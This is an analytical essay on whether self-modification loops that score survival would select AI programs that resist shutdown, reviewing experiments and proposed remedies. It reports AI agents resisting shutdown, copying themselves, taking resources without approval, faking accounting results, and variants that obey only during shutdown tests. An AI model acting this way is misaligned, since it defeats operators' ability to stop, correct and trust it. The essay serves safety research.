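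Two studies from 2026 reached different results on whether threats of deletion make AI agents misbehave. Mia Hopman and colleagues tested agents for scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal that their operators do not share. *SurvAIval* reports that in their study, removing a deletion threat nearly eliminated scheming by Gemini 3 Pro under one modified prompt. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) found no such effect when they gave ten models office-like tasks with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In one task, an agent short of money for cloud services could take credits from another team without approval.

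The models took such shortcuts in 5.1% of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases. Telling agents that their existence was at stake lowered the rate by half a percentage point. Blocking the official procedure raised it from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Agents that had permission to use the shortcut used it less when it was useless for the task. Most of this behaviour looks like an effort to complete the task.

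The disagreement may be less serious than it appears. The starting rate was 4 in 210, so the experiment could easily have missed a doubling caused by the threat. Its agents could also usually finish the task by the official route, whereas in the Carnegie Mellon scenarios taking the right step ended or restricted the agent. A threat may matter mainly when complying brings about the threatened outcome. Differences between models could explain the rest, since Claude Haiku 5.5 responded strongly to milder stakes and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

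Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *Survive at All Costs*. They put a model in charge of a company's accounts and warned it that repeated losses would lead to its dismissal. All four models they tested reported profits correctly in the two good years. In the last of three bad years, each model faked the result in two to four of its five runs. Because the threat was present throughout, comparing good and bad years cannot show whether the models faked results because of the threat or because they generally tend to avoid reporting bad news.

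They also gave 20 models 1,000 choices between a safe action that could lead to shutdown and a harmful one that would avoid it. Each model had to write one thought for users to see and an "inner" thought hidden from them. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful action in 0.9% of its visible thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones. Asking for a hidden thought encourages a model to make it differ from the visible one, as in fiction about a two-faced machine. When Lu and colleagues instead asked three small models for a single choice, they chose harm in 4% to 8% of cases, compared with 14% to 46% in their inner thoughts. Reminding one of these models that a program can't help anyone after it is shut down then raised its rate of harmful choices from 8.2% to 46.4%. Reminding it of its own value raised the rate only to 14.6%.

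Shutdown threats may also affect how many copies of itself an agent makes. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models, with ten runs for each condition, on keeping an overloaded online service running, which they could do by starting more copies of themselves. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in nine of ten runs, but in only two when the instructions forbade it to use the cluster's resources. When the instructions also threatened shutdown for failure, it copied itself in three. The number of runs with more copies than the task needed rose from zero to two. This is weak evidence, because even if the threat had no effect, both of those runs would fall in the threatened group about a quarter of the time.

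In the same study's second setting, an outside process kept shrinking the service. Claude Sonnet 4 never made too many copies in the first setting but did so in nine of ten runs in the second. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that a threat to survival can override safe behaviour. But the instructions told the agent to keep its service continuously available despite the reductions. An agent with no interest in its own survival could have made the copies just to follow those instructions.

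### What selection would have to work with

The earlier example program, with a monthly breakdown risk of 10% and a shutdown risk of 5%, shows how much these differences could matter under a survival rule. If it blocked shutdown as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the right outcome in the Carnegie Mellon scenarios, roughly 57% of the time, its monthly survival score would be about 0.881. At Gemini 4 Argon's rate of at most 4%, the score would be about 0.857. The gap is slightly larger than variant B's advantage over the original program.

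At the low rates Biyani and colleagues measured, selection would be much weaker. A program that ignored 1.4% of stop requests would gain only 0.0006, far too little for a loop to detect in a thousand runs. The pressure therefore depends on the kind of shutdown in the loop's tests. Plain interruptions with a signature check would give the loop little to select at first, while situations in which the agent learns that it is about to be deleted would give the loop much more.

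These figures compare different models, whereas a self-modifying program usually keeps its model and edits the instructions and tools around it. Those edits can also change how the program responds to shutdown. An edit that dropped the sentences giving shutdown priority would undo the change that raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate compliance from 84% to 100%. An edit that removed a signature check to save time could have the effect seen in Claude Fable 5. If the loop's tests included shutdowns and either edit let the program keep running through some of them, that would count as an improvement under the rule.

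A loop that retrains its model could change the response more directly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single answers that argued for the value of the model's continued operation. The researchers then tested these models in 36 longer conversations on topics such as shutdown, replacement and lockout. The version with the strongest effect kept defending its existence in these conversations. In one that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, it argued its case clearly without refusing or deceiving anyone. A loop could add a few such answers to its training data because they came from runs that scored well for other reasons.

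Most of the dispute about why systems resist shutdown doesn't affect selection. Variants that outlast the same number of stop commands earn the same score, whether they stay on to finish their work, to avoid deletion or because they doubt the operator's authority. The cause does affect how they behave later. An agent that resists only while a task is unfinished will stop resisting once the task is done, unless selection also favours leaving the task unfinished, as it did in Space Invaders.

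Requests for resources could matter even more than shutdown. They drew the most resistance in *SurvAIval*, and a score that measures survival by storage or money penalises compliance with them. Suppose the operators of a storage-gathering agent like the one Dodgson and colleagues trained ask for half its space back. The rule would drop a run in which the agent agreed, because it would end with less storage than it started with, but would keep a run in which the agent held on to the space and found a little more. A designer who tested only for obedience to stop commands would not see the resulting change. Operators presumably also reclaim storage, budgets and permissions far more often than they shut a program down for good, so the loop would have many more occasions to select against giving things up.

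## Can the rule be changed so that it does not reward avoiding shutdown?

A survival rule rewards a program for escaping shutdown only because its score counts obeying a shutdown as a loss. A designer can change the score, change the system's goals, or add conditions that no score can override. Most of these remedies block variant B, the program whose slow replies let it escape half of its shutdowns, but they differ in which other modifications they allow.

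### Leaving operator shutdown out of the score

When a patient moves abroad halfway through a drug trial, the researchers don't record a death. They count the months they observed and then take the patient out of the calculation, which statisticians call censoring. A survival rule can treat operator shutdown the same way. In the earlier example, the score then depends only on the breakdown risk b:

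S = 1 − b

The original program, with b at 0.10, now scores 0.90. Variant B also scores 0.90, so a rule that requires an increase rejects it. Variant A, which halves breakdowns, scores 0.95 and passes. Variant C's fault reports no longer count against it, and they raise its score once they lead to any useful repairs. If the system measures survival by storage or money, the designer has to make the same exception for resources that operators take back.

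The new score also stops rewarding good conduct. Variant E, which made fewer of the mistakes that lead operators to stop it, scores 0.90, the same as the original. Evasion can still be accepted by chance, because the score neither rewards nor penalizes it. If the loop compares 100 runs of each version, B passes about 45% of the time, as would any other edit that doesn't affect breakdowns. Under the old score, B passed 64% of the time.

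A larger danger comes from changes that prevent breakdowns and shutdowns by the same means. Suppose a variant keeps copies of itself on computers that its operators don't control. When one machine fails, another takes over, which halves the breakdown risk. The variant scores 0.95 and the rule accepts it, although its operators may no longer be able to stop it. Changes like this are likely to occur, since backups and automatic restarts are ordinary ways to make software reliable.

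Censoring also assumes that subjects who leave a study face the same risks as those who stay. If a trial loses track of its sickest patients, the drug will look better than it is. Suppose a variant detects half of its approaching crashes and gets its operators to shut it down before they happen. Its recorded breakdown risk falls to 0.05 and its score rises to 0.95, although it stops working as often as before. Operators might welcome this if the program asked for help, but it would score just as well if it misbehaved to provoke those shutdowns.

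### Compensating the system for being stopped

Another approach changes the agent's goal. Soares and colleagues began with an agent that pursues its normal goal unless somebody presses a shutdown button, and gets a fixed reward for shutting down if they do. Depending on the size of the reward, the agent can have a reason to prevent the press or to cause it. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that somebody presses the button. If shutting down is worth 4, the agent expects 7 on average, so it would gain by giving up 1 to ensure that nobody presses the button. If shutting down is worth 16, it expects 13, so it would gain by giving up 1 to ensure that somebody does.

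Utility indifference, an idea of the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, replaces the fixed reward with one that adjusts. Let U_N be the agent's normal utility, U_S a utility that rewards shutting down, and a the action the agent takes before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. Its combined utility is then:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

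The first part of f(a) adds the reward the agent would have expected from carrying on. The second part subtracts the reward it expects from shutting down. If normal work is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 4, f is 6, so the agent gets 10 whether or not the button is pressed. If influencing the button reduced its reward by 1, it would get 9 in both cases. Once somebody presses the button, f is fixed, and the agent can increase its reward only by shutting down properly.

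The same idea could be applied to an acceptance rule by giving every run that operators stop the score it would have been expected to reach if it had continued. In the example, the original program, B and C would each score 0.90, the same as with censoring.

The method is seriously flawed for a system that modifies itself because it gives the agent no reason to preserve its ability to shut down. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose leaving out the code that halts the machines saves work worth 0.1 but makes a shutdown worse by 100. The adjustment f then rises by 100.1, which compensates the agent for the damage and adds the 0.1 it saved. The agent's expected utility is now 10.1 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it leaves out the code. They proved that this happens however small the saving and however large the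 damage. A loop that credited stopped runs would likewise accept an edit that deleted the stop-handling code and reduced breakdowns very slightly.

The second defect is that an agent can gain by arranging to be shut down after bad luck, much like the program that gets itself stopped before each crash. An agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. Normal operation is then worth 10, and the adjustment gives the agent 10 on tails as well. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press it.

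Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might repair the second defect, but that the first is harder to fix. The version Armstrong was preparing at the time avoids the first defect but still leads agents to take bad gambles. The LessWrong article *utility indifference* describes another version, which adds the difference between the best results available with and without shutdown. It reports that researchers now consider this version flawed too, partly because the formula subtracts a utility, so an agent may gain by lowering that utility.

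The rule would also have to define shutdown. An agent in charge of a half-finished building could endanger people by stopping immediately, but if it is allowed to make the site safe first, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and takes it inside. This lowers the average reward for carrying to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, and a more capable robot might learn to disable its off switch. Some learning methods avoid this problem without compensation because interruptions never enter their estimates.

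Deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's records censors the data, which may create a new bias. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, as if it had decided to stop. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns.

Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, an interruption replaces it half the time with a stop worth 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Q-learning adds 9 to the immediate reward and Sarsa adds 4.5 on average, so only Sarsa learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa learn from the action it would have chosen instead of the one forced on it.

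Their proofs cover learning in the long run. The agent must keep exploring, so interruptions can't happen every time at first, though they may become almost certain later. The proofs also concern temporary interruptions, after which the agent acts as if nobody will interrupt it again. When several agents learn side by side, each also sees the effects of interruptions on the others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2017) shows that agents that learn independently need to detect interruptions and remove the affected observations.

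Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search over whole behaviours could have the same property. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that methods such as genetic algorithms do not have it. These methods try out a complete behaviour and measure its total reward, so any reward lost to an interruption lowers the score. They can therefore favour agents that hide from supervision or disable an off switch, and agents that merely look acceptable to the supervisor.

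A self-modification loop works the same way, since it runs each variant as a whole and keeps or drops it based on its score. If the variants learn by Q-learning, each may ignore interruptions during its own training, but the loop still selects the variants that are interrupted least. Langlois and Everitt point out that ignoring changes to its actions also makes an agent less robust, because it will fail to notice and avoid damage to its own body. A designer who used this method to keep a robot from learning to avoid being stopped would have to accept that it protects its motors less well.

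### Having no preference about how long to run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between histories of equal length. A pump controller trained this way would prefer 30 days with a dry tunnel to 30 days with a flooded one, but would have no preference between running for 30 days and running for 60.

Having no preference between two options is different from valuing them equally. Someone who values two holidays equally will take whichever comes with a free breakfast, but someone who finds a beach holiday and a mountain holiday too different to compare may still be undecided after one hotel adds breakfast. Thornley wants the agent to be undecided in this second way about how long it runs, so that it won't accept even a small loss to make a shutdown more or less likely.

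To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues run each one through the same small task several times. The agent can make a run longer by delaying its shutdown. Its reward is its result divided by the best possible result for the length it chose, and the reward shrinks each time it repeats a length. If every repeat multiplies the reward by 0.9, an agent whose first three runs were all long gets about 73% as much for a fourth long run as for a short run done equally well. The agent can't tell which lengths it chose before, so its best policy is to choose a length at random and then do the task as well as it can.

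In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), simple agents trained this way to collect coins on a grid learned both habits. The group later extended the method to larger neural networks and a language model, which kept the habits in situations they had not seen in training. These results are encouraging, but an agent that chooses at random will still sometimes delay its shutdown when it gives up nothing by doing so. The proposal assumes that resisting shutdown usually requires the agent to give something up, and that the agent will be unwilling to do so.

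If the idea is applied to the acceptance rule, survival can no longer be the score, because two runs of equal length have survived equally long. The loop would have to compare the work done instead. Variant B then gains nothing, because its only advantage is longer runs. Variant A also gains nothing if a breakdown ends a run, which defeats the designer's purpose. The designer can restore A's advantage by letting only operators end a run and counting a breakdown as lost working time within it. But if the loop still uses an ordinary survival rule, training the agent to be neutral gives no lasting protection, because the loop will replace the agent with any variant that lasts longer.

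*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes a more radical change, which is to make shutdown the agent's goal. Such an agent would press its own off-button if it gained control of it, so the goal works as a tripwire. If the agent becomes able to escape human control, it turns itself off instead of doing harm. Operators could get useful work from it by letting it shut down only after the work was finished.

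The main objection is that the agent would have a reason to manipulate people into stopping it, perhaps by threatening to do damage. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is less serious than it looks, but it seems more serious if the goal becomes an acceptance rule. The original program has a 4.5% chance of being shut down by its operators in a month (0.90 × 0.05). Variant C, which reports its faults honestly, has a 7.2% chance, so a rule that rewarded shutdown would keep it. But a variant that corrupted its operators' files until they stopped it 20% of the time would have an 18% chance (0.90 × 0.20), and the rule would rank it above Variant C.

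### Scoring the task instead of survival

Most designers who consider a survival rule want a program that keeps doing its job when parts fail. They could measure that directly, for example by counting only the hours when operators want the program running and taking the share of those hours in which it works. The hours B gains by ignoring stop requests then don't count, so B scores 0.90 again and A scores 0.95.

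On this measure alone, the variant with copies beyond its operators' reach also scores 0.95. Measuring the task has an advantage because an outside evaluator can also check other behaviour, including whether the program still stops, and reject a variant that does better at one thing but worse at another.

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, measured how often such conflicts arise. When a language-model agent failed at something, it could write itself a new rule of behaviour. A separate program then replayed up to three failed sessions and up to two protected sessions, in which something had gone right. It accepted the rule if the relevant score rose by at least 0.05 in a failed session and no score fell by that much in any session. The agents could not edit the evaluator, the stored sessions or the acceptance test.

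The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the program accepted 1,244. It rejected 383 based on replayed sessions. Of these, 172 did not fix the original failure, and the other 211 fixed it but damaged something that used to work. A test that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211. This experiment did not involve survival, but a survival rule has the same flaw when it accepts an edit that prevents crashes but breaks the response to a stop command.

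That result may overstate the protection. If a check of the stop command were one of 100 protected sessions, and the program drew two at random for each decision, it would test the stop command in only 2% of decisions. In one of the three sets of tasks, the program couldn't replay sessions, so it relied on whether failures became rarer in later sessions. That method cannot detect damage elsewhere, and the program rejected no changes in that set.

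Rules that pass individually can also do harm together. In AppWorld, a set of tasks with everyday apps, the advantage of GPT-5.6 Luna agents with the harness over ordinary agents fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the run to −0.016 in the last, as the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. A further check on the whole set of rules did not catch the decline. Agents with the harness had higher average task scores in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues did not test agents whose new rules all took effect without a check, so the benefit of checking is unknown. They also assume that the agent is not trying to defeat the evaluator.

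A loop that compares each variant only with its parent can lose a property gradually. If it tolerates a fall of four percentage points in obedience to stop commands, ten edits could take a program from 100% to 60%. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, avoid this by measuring every change against the starting point. Their Goal Drift Index combines four differences between a model's first answer and its current one:

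GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Distribution here means the overall pattern of recent answers. The loop halts if the index passes 0.44, if an answer breaks all of its stated constraints, or if the model seems likely to lose earlier gains. Across 189 tasks, average quality rose by 18.3% for writing code, 16.8% for mathematics and 3.8% for truthful answers, and average drift was about 0.34. The model never broke the constraints in code or mathematics, but it broke them 170 times in the truthfulness tasks, mostly by making things up.

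This is limited evidence about self-modification. The procedure prompts a fixed model, Qwen3-8B, to improve its answers and never changes the model itself. Sahoo and colleagues ran no comparison without the safeguards, and the paper gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. The index could also miss variant B completely, since a program can respond late to stop requests without changing its ordinary output.

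### Limits that no score can override

A designer may want to forbid some dangerous changes however well they score. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes such limits, though nobody has built the system yet. A change must improve performance on tasks the system has not seen, meet a safety threshold, add no unapproved permissions and be reversible. The agent may set itself new subgoals within its mission, but changing the mission requires the owner's approval. A new agent made by combining two others starts with at most the permissions that both parents had and the owner approves. The agent can't edit its permissions, its evaluator or its shutdown controls, and the design excludes any goal of self-preservation.

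In the example, the limit on permissions blocks the variant that copies itself elsewhere, provided it needs access to new computers. This limit doesn't affect variant B, which needs no new permission. A shutdown control that doesn't depend on the program's reply stops B. If a separate supervisor ends the process, answering slowly no longer helps, and B's shutdown risk returns to 0.05. Its score is then 0.855, the same as its parent's, even under the original survival rule. Reporting faults still lowers the score, so limits alone don't make the survival rule favour honesty.

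*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a working agent that rewrites its own prompts, tools and core code under several of these limits. Other language models review each change, and a fingerprint of the code ensures that only the reviewed version goes live. The operator's emergency stop goes to a separate supervisor program that ends all the agent's processes before the agent can handle the message. The spending limit is also outside the agent's control.

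The agent follows a constitution whose protected core includes a principle of continuity. This principle describes the agent as a single entity with an unbroken history and treats its memory as essential. On its own, it could give the agent a reason to resist replacement. But under another principle, the operator keeps authority over shutdown, rollback and replacement, and under a separate rule, no code, prompt or argument based on the constitution may delay an emergency stop.

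One copy of the system, called Hope, had run for 161 days by 6 August 2026 and made 1,085 changes to itself. Reviewers had recently blocked 63.5% of its attempted changes. Razzhigaev and colleagues recorded no case of it resisting shutdown. This is the longest relevant record of a self-modifying agent, but it covers a single lineage, and they don't report how many times operators tried to stop it. Its changes had to satisfy reviewers rather than raise a survival score, so we can't tell from this record whether the limits would hold under selection for survival.

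One incident shows how protection against accidents can overlap with resistance. After almost all the work that the agent had not yet saved to its history was deleted, a rescue mechanism built earlier activated before an operator reset the system. Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that an agent may develop its own ways of preserving its work, but the supervisor must keep the power to halt or replace the agent.

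The limits also depend on the owner's settings. In its most permissive mode, Ouroboros may edit protected files if reviewers agree, and in one cheaper setting no reviewer checks how a change affects the whole program. An agent that can choose which language model it runs on could switch to one that refuses fewer requests, without any suspicious change to its code.

Soares and colleagues object more generally to building "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread, when a sensible engineer would redesign the toaster. Penalties for particular kinds of bad behaviour leave the agent with a reason to search for kinds nobody has listed. A survival rule with outside limits has the same weakness even if no variant plans anything, because the loop still rewards any evasion the limits don't cover.

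### A shutdown test as a veto

The last remedy adds a second condition to the rule:

accept m if S(A + m) > S(A), and A + m stops in every shutdown test

Ten tests would almost certainly catch B, which escapes half of its shutdowns. But a variant that ignored 1.4% of stop requests, one of the rates measured earlier in coding agents, would pass all ten 87% of the time. The loop would need about 213 tests for a 95% chance of catching this variant.

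Repeated selection creates another problem if the score still counts shutdown as death. Evasion still raises the score, and the veto removes only evasion that appears during the test. Suppose one edit in 100 makes a program escape half of all stops, while one in 10,000 does so only outside the test. About one in a thousand programs of the first kind would pass ten tests, as would all of the second. Of the evasive programs that pass, about 91% behave differently when tested. After 5,000 proposals, there is a 39% chance that at least one program of the second kind has appeared. If the loop accepts it, later edits that restore obedience will lower its survival score, so the loop will tend to reject them. The programs in Avida that played dead during tests evolved under the same kind of pressure.

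Yang suggests keeping some tests hidden and replacing others regularly with cases drawn from real failures. Varying the time, wording and source of the stop command would also help. But each rejection reveals something about the test, and a system that proposes thousands of edits can use that information even if the questions stay secret. Operators can reduce this risk by checking whether the system obeys real stop commands in live use, which is the kind of check that finally worked in Avida.

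The veto works best if the designer also leaves operator shutdown out of the score. A program that obeyed only during tests would then gain nothing by disobeying elsewhere, and could spread only by chance or along with a useful change. Both remain a risk over thousands of edits, which is a reason to keep the test even after removing the reward for evasion.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Evidence under repeated self-modification |
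|---|---|---|---|
| Leave operator shutdown out of the score | The direct reward for escaping a stop | Copies beyond the operators' reach, evasion by chance, stops that hide breakdowns | None |
| Utility indifference | Any reason to pay to prevent a stop, in simple cases | No reason to preserve stop-handling code, and a reason to cause stops after bad luck | None; the results are theoretical |
| Safely interruptible learning | The effect of interruptions on what Q-learning or modified Sarsa learns | Selection among whole variants, and blindness to some damage | None |
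| Preferences only between runs of equal length | The agent's reason to pay for a longer run | Delay that costs nothing, and replacement by longer-lasting variants | None; training experiments only |
| Shutdown as the goal | The agent's reason to stay on | A reason to provoke a shutdown | None |
| Task robustness with an outside evaluator | The reward for running when nobody wants the program | Damage the evaluator doesn't check, and harm from accepted changes in combination | Yes for task performance in the Self-Healing Harness, but not for shutdown |
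| Limits outside the rule | Unapproved permissions, and control over the stop | The reward for forms of evasion the limits don't cover | One Ouroboros lineage with 1,085 changes, without a survival score |
| Shutdown test as a veto | Resistance that appears in the test | Resistance that appears only outside the test | None for AI shutdown; programs in Avida evolved around a similar test |
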